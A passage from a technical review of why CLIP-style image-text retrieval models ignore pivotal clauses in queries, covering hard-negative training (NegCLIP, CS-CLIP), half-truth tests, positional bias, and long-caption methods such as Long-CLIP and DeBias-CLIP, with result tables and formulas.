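| X-VLM | 61.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| BLIP | 63.5 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 48.8 |

With all words shuffled, CLIP loses about a third of its successes and BLIP about a fifth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these losses marginal for most models, which understates them. But guessing would find the right photograph only 0.02% of the time, so the models keep most of their ability even on texts like "eating the grass horse the".

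Contrastive training is retrieval within a batch, so a model can reach a low training loss while treating each caption as an unordered set of words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Tejankar and others replaced the training captions with unordered words and saw no significant loss in zero-shot image classification.

However, this experiment is only indirect evidence about pivotal clauses. A scrambled caption still contains every word, including any "no" and "text", so the experiment shows only that models can often do without word order. A more direct test would be to delete one clause from each caption and measure retrieval again.

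### NegCLIP puts altered captions in the batch

If training lacks twins, the obvious remedy is to add them. An easier approximation is to put similar pairs in the same batch. *Linking Representations with Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) did this for a CLIP model trained on a single graphics card, with only 153 pairs per batch. Its method uses the model's own vectors to find each pair's nearest neighbours and puts them in the same batch. Unlike twins, these neighbours usually differ in many ways at once.

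Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated the altered captions automatically, using software that swaps two elements of the same kind, such as two nouns, two adjectives or two verb phrases. For example, a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water becomes one in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. Each caption has up to five altered versions, and training draws one at random in each pass. For each image in a batch, the method also adds one of the three images with the closest CLIP vectors, along with that image's caption and an altered version of the caption.

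A batch of $N$ images now has $2N$ captions. Each image's loss includes all $2N$ in the denominator, so an encoder that ignores word order can no longer bring the loss close to zero. The text-to-image half of the loss has no terms for the altered captions, because no image matches them.

They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on COCO in this way for five passes, with batches of 1,024, and called the result NegCLIP. They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the hard negatives, to separate the effect of the negatives from that of the extra training.

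| | Guessing (%) | CLIP (%) | Fine-tuned without hard negatives (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object stands in which relation | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Which attribute belongs to which object | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Original word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Original word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Recall@1, images from text, COCO | 0.02 | 30 | 42 | 41 |

The model fine-tuned without hard negatives best supports the missing-twin argument. Its retrieval improved by 12 points, but its accuracy at picking the original word order fell by 10 points on COCO and 9 on Flickr30k. So training that improves a model's matching of whole captions can also make it less sensitive to how the words fit together.

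NegCLIP's gains are harder to interpret. It was trained on the same kind of swaps that the word-order tests contain, so its high scores there are unsurprising. On the relation test, accuracy rose from 47% to 99% for "wearing" and from 57% to 100% for "eating", but it stayed at 50% for "to the left of" and "to the right of" and fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". The two left-right relations make up about two thirds of the test cases, but they count for little in the overall 81% because it is averaged over relations rather than over test cases.

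This pattern suggests that NegCLIP learned in part to reject implausible sentences. No photograph shows grass eating a horse, so a model can place that caption's vector far from every image without checking the one it is matching. But when a caption says which of two objects is on the left, either order is plausible, so the model has to check the image. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025) make a similar criticism when summarising earlier work in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, where they say that training on hard negatives alone often teaches patterns specific to those negatives.

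The attribute test has a related weakness. According to *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, 79.8% of the test's correct captions contain attribute-object pairings that also occur in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the captions with swapped attributes. A model fine-tuned on COCO can therefore score higher just by favouring familiar pairings. On synthetic images with controlled pairings, the accuracy of nine CLIP models fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar.

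Training on hard negatives can also make a model too sensitive to rewording. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) found that CLIP models fine-tuned this way lower a caption's score even when a rewording keeps its meaning. Adding such rewordings to the training data as correct captions reduced the problem, but the models still performed far worse than people.

Kwon and colleagues train with hard negatives and add two losses for the text encoder. The first trains the encoder to produce a vector from which a frozen language model can reconstruct a different caption of the same image. The second trains it to place paraphrases closer together than unrelated sentences. The reconstruction loss can penalise the encoder for dropping a clause even if the batch contains no near-identical example that differs in that clause, provided that the other caption mentions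 the same fact. Their model, READ-CLIP, averages 64.1% on five tests of sentence composition, compared with 59.6% for NegCLIP and 52.0% for plain CLIP.

### Half-truths

In the tests above, the wrong caption usually rearranges the right one. A searcher is more likely to start with a short description and add details. Each added clause should lower the score of any image that contradicts it. Kargi and colleagues tested this with the false additions described earlier, which they call half-truths. The figures here come from the study's latest version and differ from those in early versions.

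Each test item starts with an image and its caption. A language model, given only the caption, extracts entity units, which are noun phrases with their attributes ("brown horse"), and relation units, which link two entities ("horse near barn"). For each unit, the model writes foils, which are versions with one small change that should make the unit false, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn".

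The anchor is a short, correct description consisting of one entity unit. The half-truth adds a foil, an incorrect version of another unit, to the anchor. The model passes if it scores the anchor as a better match for the image than the half-truth, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

The language model that writes the foils does not process the image, so some foils turn out to be true. To address this, Kargi and colleagues screened the items with a multimodal language model, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 review them and propose replacements, and then checked every remaining candidate by hand. This left 1,437 comparisons, 757 with an added entity and 680 with an added relation. The main set has 509 comparisons on COCO images, with foils from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A second set uses COCO images with foils from a Mistral model, and a third uses images from CC3M, a collection of captioned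 web images.

CLIP's accuracy of 34.0%, mentioned earlier, comes from the main set, where it scored 40.2% for added entities and 27.8% for added relations. NegCLIP scored 53.8% overall and 62.2% for entities, but its 45.5% for relations was still below chance.

The way the false relations are constructed helps to explain why models do worse on relations. In the final test set, a false relation either has the wrong linking word or has its two entities in the wrong roles, but both entities still come from the image's own caption. For example, "A horse and a horse inside a barn" is false if the horse is outside, but the barn is in the picture, so a model that mostly matches nouns will raise the score.

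The half-truth test compares two texts for one image, whereas a search compares many images for one text. An error on the test therefore does not necessarily make a search return the wrong image. For example, adding "inside a barn" to a query may raise the score of an image of a horse outside a barn, but an image of a horse inside one may gain more and still rank first. A half-truth error shows that the false clause did not lower the image's score, so the ranking depends on how much the other images gain.

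### How a false detail can raise the score

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this happens. The first number in each vector stands for horses and the second for barns. A photograph of a horse outside a barn has the vector (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The text "a horse" has the vector (1, 0), so its cosine with the photograph is 0.80.

Now add the false detail "inside a barn", and suppose the text vector becomes (1, 0.4). Its length is $\sqrt{1.16}\approx 1.077$, so the cosine is

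$$\frac{1\times 0.8+0.4\times 0.6}{1.077}=\frac{1.04}{1.077}\approx 0.97$$

The score rises from 0.80 to 0.97 because the text now mentions a barn. Neither vector says anything about whether the horse is inside.

A false detail lowers the score only if both encoders represent the relation, and in the same direction. Suppose the vectors have a third number, positive for "inside" and negative for "outside", and the longer text is (1, 0.4, 0.4). If the image vector has 0 in that place, the cosine is 0.91, still well above 0.80. For the false detail to lower the score, the image vector would need a third number below about −0.3 before rescaling to length 1.

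### CS-CLIP trains on the parts of a caption

Kargi and colleagues propose a remedy called CS-CLIP (Component-Supervised CLIP), which supplies near-identical counterparts for the parts of a caption. It fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP model on COCO.

The preparation is the same as for the test. The language model splits each training caption into entity and relation units and writes foils for each unit. In every training step, the method draws two units per image, each with one of its foils, and encodes them as short texts of their own. It then adds a unit loss to the usual one. For image $i$ with vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, correct unit $\mathbf{u}_i$ and foil $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_i$, the image-to-text part is

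$$\ell^{\text{unit}}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau}+e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_i/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the correct units of all images in the batch, and the last term is the foil, which supplies the nearly identical text that was otherwise missing. If "horse near barn" and "horse inside barn" have the same vector, this loss cannot fall below ln 2.

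The text-to-image part of the unit loss compares each correct unit with all the images in the batch, without foils. The unit loss averages the two parts and has half the weight of the whole-caption loss, which includes NegCLIP's altered captions. After training, CS-CLIP works exactly like CLIP, with one vector per text and per image, so searching takes no more computation.

The table gives the share of half-truth comparisons in which each model scores the anchor higher. FSC-CLIP is another CLIP model fine-tuned with hard negatives, using CC3M.

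| | COCO, all (%) | COCO, added entities (%) | COCO, added relations (%) | COCO, Mistral foils (%) | CC3M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| READ-CLIP | 58.0 | 66.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 60.1 |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 67.2 | 66.2 |

CS-CLIP scores 76.4% on COCO, more than twice CLIP's score, and most of its lead over the other fine-tuned models comes from relations. The advantage shrinks when the foils or the dataset change. CS-CLIP scores 67.2% with Mistral's foils and 66.2% on CC3M, where it falls slightly below FSC-CLIP's 67.5%. Of the two, only FSC-CLIP had trained on CC3M. The CS-CLIP figures also come from the best of five training runs.

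A model could do well on this measure by always favouring the shorter text. On the stricter ordering test, CS-CLIP ranks the true addition first, the anchor second and the half-truth last in 58.2% of COCO cases, compared with 18.9% for CLIP and 32.2% for NegCLIP. On CC3M, CS-CLIP achieves this order in 42.2% of cases and FSC-CLIP in 26.8%. FSC-CLIP's narrow lead on the first measure on CC3M therefore seems to come partly from a preference for short texts.

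### The foils matter more than the splitting

CS-CLIP changes several things at once, so Kargi and colleagues also trained versions without some of them. Fine-tuning on COCO alone gave a half-truth accuracy of 43.8%, and adding the correct units without foils raised this only to 46.0%. With units and foils, but without NegCLIP's altered captions, accuracy was 76.2%, almost the same as with the full method.

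Another version put entity and relation foils into whole captions, without a separate loss on units. On COCO, it reached 66.5% for entities and 82.7% for relations, an average of about 74.6%. On CC3M, the average was 66.9%, slightly better than CS-CLIP. The whole-caption version used a larger batch, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But it suggests that the improvement comes mainly from having plenty of foils and that splitting the caption adds comparatively little.

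The results also depend on the type of twin. With foils for entities only, the whole-caption version scored 36.5% on relations, below NegCLIP. None of the edits turns "there is text" into "there is no text", so this training helps little with the van example. CS-CLIP scores 32.8% on NegBench, a test of negated descriptions, compared with 30.6% for CLIP.

A fine-tuning comparison by Kargi and colleagues also supports the point that both encoders must represent a relation. Accuracy on added relations was 50.6% when they fine-tuned only the text encoder, 47.1% when they fine-tuned only the image encoder, and 79.2% when they fine-tuned both. For added entities, accuracy stayed between 72.0% and 74.4% whichever encoders they fine-tuned. If fine-tuning is a fair test of what each encoder lacks, CLIP's relation errors cannot be attributed to the text encoder alone.

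Unlike the test items, the training foils had no manual check. In a sample of 1,000, a multimodal language model labeled 24.6% as accidentally true, so training may often have penalized correct descriptions. This estimate is itself uncertain, because the model's labels matched human judgments on only 55.8% of relation cases. CS-CLIP scored 60.4% on added relations in the main set when trained on foils from Mistral, against 79.2% with foils from Qwen. The Mistral-trained version also scored lower on the test set with Mistral's own foils, so the gap probably reflects foil quality and not just a match in style between training and test foils.

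### The effect on retrieval

Ordinary retrieval does not get worse. The table shows average Recall@1 on COCO and Flickr8k, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. Kargi and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels for the two retrieval directions, so the table swaps them back. They give CLIP 52.5% for finding COCO images from text and 34.3% for finding texts from images, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 30% and 50%.

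| | Images from text (%) | Texts from images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.2 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives | 56.7 | 71.7 |
| NegCLIP | 52.7 | 65.9 |
| CS-CLIP | 56.8 | 71.7 |

CS-CLIP does much better than CLIP, but plain fine-tuning on COCO does just as well as CS-CLIP, so the unit loss explains none of the gain. This fits the scrambled-caption experiments, since a model that has learned to use a particular clause will not score higher on a collection that seldom requires it. Average zero-shot classification accuracy falls from 63.6% for CLIP to 62.0% after plain fine-tuning and 59.9% for CS-CLIP.

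CS-CLIP outperforms CLIP on some tests of sentence composition but not on others. Across 16 tests, average accuracy at choosing the right caption for an image rises from 52.1% for CLIP to 57.8% for CS-CLIP. Much of this gain comes from a few tests, including those by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, where the score rises from 48.5% to 86.9%. Several of the tests draw their images from COCO or a related collection. CS-CLIP does no better than CLIP on Winoground, whose caption pairs contain the same words in different orders (29.8% for both models), or on ColorSwap, which swaps the colours of two objects (60.7% for CLIP and 59.0% for CS-CLIP).

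Seven of the tests also include altered images, so they can measure how well a model chooses between similar images for one text, which is the choice that matters in a search. CLIP averages 38.6% on this, plain fine-tuning 39.4% and CS-CLIP 39.8%. CS-CLIP's improvement of 1.2 points over CLIP is very small compared with the 42 points on half-truths.

A likely reason is that the training foils are all texts, so they appear only in the half of the loss that compares texts for one image. The other half, which compares images for one text, would need pairs of nearly identical images, such as the same van with and without lettering. NegCLIP's neighbouring images are a rough substitute. Krojer and colleagues came closer when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageCoDe, using near-identical wrong images.

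## Why later sentences count for less

A clause's position in a description also affects the ranking. Text beyond the encoder's length limit has no influence, and text within the limit tends to have less influence the later it comes.

### Text beyond the limit

CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, or about three or four sentences, and SigLIP's reads at most 64. Anything after the limit is cut off, so two queries that differ only there get exactly the same vector, and neither probing nor adjusting that vector can recover the missing clause.

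Long descriptions regularly exceed the limit. Those in DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions, average 141.5 tokens, so CLIP receives only about half of a typical one. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that nearly all the long captions it examined exceeded both limits, and that 22% to 40% exceeded 248 tokens, the limit of an extended version of CLIP.

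Truncation rarely affects short captions. COCO captions average 13.5 tokens, and the van query has about 20. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that SigLIP2's token limit affected at most four captions, with Greek the worst case. Counting a query's tokens shows whether it is truncated.

### Text within the limit

An encoder may also make poor use of text it does receive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, tested this on 200 photographs of busy streets with captions of about 100 words. As they gave CLIP more of each caption, Recall@1 rose only slowly after the first 20 tokens, so they concluded that CLIP's effective length is no more than 20 tokens.

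One explanation involves CLIP's position embeddings, the vectors it adds to tokens to mark word order. CLIP learns a separate vector for each of the 77 positions. Most captions in its training data are short, so training seldom adjusted the later vectors.

However, a 20-token cut-off is too strict. Lavoie and colleagues compared retrieval using the first two sentences of a caption, which together average nearly 50 tokens, with retrieval using only the first. In image-to-text retrieval, dropping the second sentence lowered the score of OpenAI's CLIP by 9.5 points on DOCCI and 21.5 points on Urban1k, a version of the street collection enlarged to 1,000 images. CLIP evidently uses the second sentence, most of which lies beyond token 20.

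The slow rise after 20 tokens could also mean that later sentences contain less information that distinguishes the images. To separate position from content, Lavoie and colleagues kept the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. Each copy adds almost no information but pushes the useful words back by about five tokens. Retrieval got worse for all four models: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model from the open-source project OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. The drop was much larger for the two SigLIP models, even with one or two copies. With five copies, a typical caption comes close to SigLIP's token limit, so truncation may add to the drop there, but truncation cannot explain the effect of a single copy.

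The filler sentences might also do some harm by their content, so a cleaner test keeps the same sentences and changes only their order. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first two sentences of the DOCCI captions, all four models did worse, and SigLIP2 fell furthest, by 8.5 points. For both SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. Part of the drop may come from words such as "it" now appearing before the thing they refer to. The effect also varies between collections. On Urban1k, the swap barely changed how well OpenAI's CLIP retrieved images (a gain of 0.1 points).

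CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, while SigLIP's passes it in both directions. SigLIP is the more sensitive of the two, so CLIP's one-way flow cannot be the main cause of the bias.

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, isolated the effect of position more strictly. They split each Urban1k caption into six segments, kept one, and moved it through all six positions, filling the rest of the text with padding, the blank tokens that normally follow a short caption. They tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that Zhang and colleagues had retrained to accept 248 tokens. Every segment worked best at the start of the text, wherever it came from in the original caption. Using only the first segment, the model retrieved the right image 58.1% of the time when the segment was at the start and 27.8% when it was at the end.

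### The opening summary as a shortcut

Most DOCCI captions fit in Long-CLIP's input, but the model still depends heavily on how they begin. Lavoie and colleagues found that its Recall@1 for image retrieval fell by 9.7 points when they swapped the captions' first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1 points when they removed the first.

They attribute this to how people and language models write long captions. The first sentence usually summarizes the picture, and the rest add details. One caption from DOCCI begins "A high angle view of an old faded street corner" and only then mentions an orange spray-painted word. The 1.2 million captions in ShareGPT4V, the collection used to train Long-CLIP, follow the same pattern.

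The opening summary of a long caption is often enough to pick out the right image in a contrastive batch, so learning to use the later sentences would hardly reduce the loss. CLIP's original training on short captions makes this shortcut even easier, because the model is already good at matching a single short sentence at the front of the text. Training on long captions can therefore leave the model relying on the same few tokens as before.

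One measurement fits this account well. For Long-CLIP on DOCCI, the average cosine similarity between an image and its summary sentence was 0.320, while the average between an image and its full caption was 0.308. The additional sentences are true of the image, yet they lowered the score slightly. This is weak evidence by itself, because text length can affect the score in other ways.

Lavoie and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from other tokens. In the last layer of the text encoder, the attention weight from the end marker to token $j$ is

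$$m_j=\frac{\mathbf{q}_{\text{end}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_{\text{end}}$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from the end marker and from token $j$, and $D$ is their length. A higher weight means that more of the token's information goes into the end marker, and so into the text vector. In Long-CLIP, the average weight was highest for the earliest tokens and fell steadily after about the tenth position.

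Those early tokens usually belong to the summary, so either position or content could explain the high weights. Lavoie and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first and fourth sentences swapped. The earliest positions still had the highest weights, but the weights between positions 50 and 100, where the summary now was, rose by about 0.2. Both position and content therefore seem to matter. But these weights describe only the last layer, and information from later tokens may reach the end marker in earlier layers.

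An experiment by Wu and Albreiki suggests that sentence order in the long captions explains only part of the bias. They retrained Long-CLIP on captions with the sentences in random order. Moving the first segment to the end then lowered the score by 19.9 points, compared with 30.3 points for the ordinary version, so shuffling removed about a third of the effect. Much of the rest may come from CLIP's original training, which they did not repeat.

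Training data also seems to contribute to position bias in text-only search. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that retrieval worked best near whichever position the fine-tuning data emphasized, and that balanced data weakened the bias.

The harm from reordering long captions is less certain than the harm from losing the summary. *HyFL-CLIP* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Long-CLIP on four collections in both search directions. Average Recall@1 was 63.2% with intact captions, 61.8% with the sentences in random order and 55.4% without the first sentence. The 1.4-point drop from random order is far smaller than the 9.7-point drop that Lavoie and colleagues found for a single swap on DOCCI. The choice of collections may explain the difference, but both studies found that removing the summary did much more harm than moving it.

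### Objects named first

Position also matters in short lists of objects. To study this, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) built the ComCO dataset in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. Each image contains two to five objects from a set of 72 everyday ones. They made the images with 3D software, which let them control the size and placement of each object. The captions are plain lists such as "cat and chair and clock and pizza".

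In the first test, which uses only text, Abbasi and colleagues compared the vector of each four-object caption with the vectors of captions that name a single object, and recorded which of the four objects was closest. If order made no difference, the object in each position would be closest about 25% of the time. With OpenAI's CLIP, the first object was closest 50.3% of the time and the fourth 6.8%. The figures were 58.1% and 9.7% for SigLIP, and 71.1% and 3.9% for a CLIP model trained on DataComp, another web collection.

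The caption's vector still holds some information about the later objects. Abbasi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each position to name the object there from the vector. With a larger OpenAI CLIP model, the classifiers were right 87.2% of the time for the first object, 30.6% for the second, 31.7% for the third and 74.5% for the fourth. The fourth object was much easier to recover than the two in the middle, even though it rarely dominated the cosine. With SigLIP, accuracy fell steadily from 97.3% for the first object to 5.8% for the fourth.

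Abbasi and colleagues then tested whether the order of objects in a caption affects how models match it with an image. Each image had a correct caption and a wrong one that swapped a real object for an absent one. In the easy version, the correct caption began with the largest object in the image, and the wrong caption began with the absent object. In the hard version, these objects came last. The table shows how often each model scored the correct caption higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

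| | ComCO, easy (%) | ComCO, hard (%) | COCO, easy (%) | COCO, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 99.6 | 52.2 | 63.5 | 26.4 |
| NegCLIP | 96.8 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 28.7 |
| SigLIP | 99.5 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 39.5 |

Putting the false object last makes it much easier to miss, and NegCLIP's training with altered captions does not prevent this. But the two versions also differ in the position of the largest object. A companion study, *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), started with captions that differed only in their last object. Moving the largest object to the end of the correct caption reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 80.5% to 60.7%. The position of the largest object therefore accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

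The first object's advantage is also less stable in longer captions. When Abbasi and colleagues added descriptive phrases between four objects, the first object's share with the larger OpenAI model fell from 48.2% to 35.3%. With simple shapes instead of everyday objects, the advantage reversed, and the first object's share was only 16.3%, compared with 32.8% for the second. For this model, the results for long captions clearly differ from those for short ones, although the researchers describe them as similar.

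Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the bias begins on the image side. Large objects have more influence on the image vector, and in a sample of 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. Training that matches text vectors to image vectors may therefore teach the text encoder to give more weight to whatever comes first. They also found that the first object's advantage grew as one CLIP model saw more training data, while two text-only encoders slightly favoured the last object. These findings fit the proposed cause, but a direct test would require training a model on captions that mention large objects late.

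### Long-CLIP stretches the position embeddings

The obvious remedy is to extend the limit and train on longer captions. Zhang and colleagues did this in Long-CLIP. They kept CLIP's first 20 position embeddings, which training had adjusted well, and stretched the other 57 to four times their length. If $E(p)$ is the original embedding for position $p$, the new one is

$$E'(p)=\begin{cases}E(p) & p\le 20\\[2pt] E\!\left(20+\dfrac{p-20}{4}\right) & p>20\end{cases}$$

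For a position between two whole numbers, the method takes a weighted average of the two nearest embeddings. For instance, new position 22 corresponds to old position 20.5, so it gets the average of the embeddings for 20 and 21. The new limit is $20+57\times 4=248$ tokens.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on about a million images with long captions, using one contrastive loss that matches the full image vector to the long caption and another that matches a simplified image vector to a short summary. The simplified vector keeps only the 32 directions in which the image vectors vary most. The second loss is meant to preserve CLIP's ability to handle short texts.

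Long-CLIP raised the smaller model's Recall@1 for images from 53.6% to 79.5% on Urban1k and from 32.7% to 40.4% on COCO. Zhang and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning on long captions, with all position embeddings stretched equally and no second loss. On the original set of 200 street images, this raised CLIP's score from 46.0% to 78.0%, almost as high as Long-CLIP's 79.0%, but on COCO it reduced the score to 21.8%. The improvement on long texts therefore comes mostly from the longer text limit and the long captions, while the uneven stretching and the second loss mainly protect retrieval with short texts.

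### DeBias-CLIP changes the training captions

In Long-CLIP, the short caption for the second loss is the opening summary, so both losses reward using it. DeBias-CLIP, the remedy that Lavoie and colleagues propose, keeps Long-CLIP's architecture and its loss on the full caption, but changes the short caption in three ways:

1. It drops the summary sentence.
2. It picks a random number of the remaining sentences and joins them in random order.
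3. It moves a random amount of padding from the end of the text to the front, just after the start marker, so that the sentences fall on later positions.

For a caption with four sentences, the short version might be some padding followed by the fourth sentence and then the second. Because this text leaves out the summary, the model can't use it to lower the loss and has to learn from details in the rest of the caption. The padding also moves the sentences to later positions, which gives those position embeddings more training.

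The next table adds the changes one at a time and shows Recall@1 for finding images with the smaller model.

| | COCO (%) | Urban1k (%) | DOCCI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Summary dropped from the short caption | 42.2 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Random sentences as well | 41.9 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Padding in front as well | 43.0 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

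Dropping the summary brings nearly all the improvement on long captions, 9.9 points on Urban1k and 5.7 on DOCCI. Random sentences and padding together help slightly with short captions but reduce the DOCCI score by 1.2 points. The large effect of dropping the summary alone is good evidence for the shortcut account.

Removing the first sentence from training captions also helped SmartCLIP, which uses a different training method. SmartCLIP normally trains on captions cut off after a random number of sentences, so they always include the opening summary. When Lavoie and colleagues trained it on full captions without the first sentence, its Recall@1 rose from 87.4% to 92.5% on Urban1k and from 78.0% to 81.8% on DOCCI. Keeping the random cutoff but starting at the second sentence brought smaller gains, to 90.1% and 79.7%.

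### Other ways to handle long text

SmartCLIP's own main change is to mask part of the image vector during training. A caption mentions only part of what is in a picture, so a small network uses the text to choose which numbers to compare and masks the rest. After training, SmartCLIP compares ordinary text and image vectors.

TULIP, another model for long texts, replaces CLIP's learned position embeddings with rotary embeddings. These rotate the vectors used to compute attention by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Text length is then no longer limited by a fixed table of positions. TULIP first trains the modified text encoder to imitate the original one, then fine-tunes it on long captions.

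Lavoie and colleagues compared these methods using larger models. The first three columns show Recall@1 for image retrieval, and the last two show how many points each model lost on DOCCI when the researchers altered the captions.

| | COCO (%) | Urban1k (%) | DOCCI (%) | First and fourth sentences swapped | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.4 | 56.1 | 63.0 | | |
| Long-CLIP | 46.3 | 86.0 | 78.6 | −8.7 | −18.3 |
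| TULIP | 46.1 | 91.1 | 79.1 | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | 48.5 | 90.1 | 82.5 | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 48.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 | −2.0 | −12.1 |

DeBias-CLIP's score drops far less than the others' when the summary moves. It still drops a lot when the summary is missing, but removing a sentence also removes information, so even an unbiased model should do worse. Some bias remains, because the swap still lowered the score by 6.1 and 6.5 points in the versions built on SigLIP and SigLIP2.

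TULIP's results show that rotary embeddings do not remove the bias. In Wu and Albreiki's test, moving the first segment back by only two positions reduced TULIP's Recall@1 from 66% to 6.5% and Long-CLIP's from 58.2% to 48.5%. TULIP may have done so much worse in this test than with swapped sentences because a long run of padding before the text is very unlike a normal caption. Lavoie and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the end marker, but this didn't reduce the bias either.

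HyFL-CLIP, a newer model, places its vectors in a curved space that suits relations between a whole and its parts. Its larger version scores 94.3% on Urban1k and 85.4% on DOCCI with intact captions, about as good as DeBias-CLIP, though Jang and colleagues did not compare the two models directly. Another recent method, *ERCLIP* (2026), encodes the sentences of a long caption separately during training, but in use it still cuts captions off at 77 tokens and loses any clause after that.

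### Position in short descriptions

A clause's position can explain why a model misses it only if the clause comes late. Most descriptions written to separate similar images, such as those in ImageCoDe, fit easily within the length limits. CLIP also made many errors on ImageCoDe's single-clause descriptions, where no other clause came before the pivotal one.

Order may still have some effect in short texts, as the ComCO results suggest. Wu and Albreiki found a weaker preference for early positions in CLIP on COCO captions. But they moved pieces of about four tokens across the whole 77-token window, so some pieces were much further from the start than the last words of a COCO caption normally are. For SigLIP, the large drop after a single filler sentence suggests even a few tokens can matter.

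The gains on long captions are also weak evidence that a remedy helps with pivotal clauses. A DOCCI description contains many details, and a model can often find the right image while missing some of them. To show that a remedy helps with late pivotal clauses, a test would need images that differ only in a detail mentioned near the end of the description.

We can check the effect of position on a single query by moving the pivotal clause to the front. The van query could become "There is no text on the van, and a man in a red shirt stands beside it". If the plain van then moves from second place to first, the order of the clauses contributed to the error. If the lettered van still ranks first, the clause's late position cannot be the main cause.

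## Whether the clause is lost in the text vector or in the comparison

Even a clause that comes early in a short query can have no effect on the ranking. This may be because the text vector loses the clause, or because the vector keeps it but the cosine comparison fails to use it.

The van example shows where the accounts differ. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the vector for the full query and $\mathbf{t}_0$ the vector for the query without the clause about text. Adding the clause changes the plain van's lead over the lettered van by

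$$(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{t}_0)\cdot(\mathbf{v}_P-\mathbf{v}_L)=\lVert\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{t}_0\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_P-\mathbf{v}_L\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two differences. On the first account, the first factor is close to zero. On the second, $\cos\varphi$ is. The middle factor is small when the image encoder misses the lettering.

### Rebuilding captions from their vectors

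The main early evidence that the clause is lost in the text vector comes from an experiment by Kamath and colleagues. They trained a language model, T5-large, to rebuild about three million web captions from their text vectors, then tested it on 18,100 new captions. Many of these described unusual combinations, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", that the model could not easily guess.

The table gives the share of captions recovered word for word. Sentence-BERT is a text-only model.

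| Example of the caption type | CLIP, small (%) | CLIP, large (%) | NegCLIP (%) | CLIP with text pretraining (%) | Sentence-BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 | 42.2 | 17.0 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 24.0 | 32.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
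| a cat yawning and a dog stretching | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| a cat that is not orange | 18.0 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 43.8 | 32.8 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Recovery generally gets worse as captions contain more objects and relations, but a single vector can hold such captions. Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically for reconstruction and recovered 92.9% of captions from its 1,024-number vectors, excluding captions with numbers or negations. They recovered 13.2% of the same captions from the small CLIP model's vectors.

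However, these rates understate what the vectors contain. Even for captions as simple as "a cat", the small CLIP model's rate was only 3.0%, partly because the language model tends to add details. For example, it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Turning "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp" also counts as a failure, although the number and the animal are both right.

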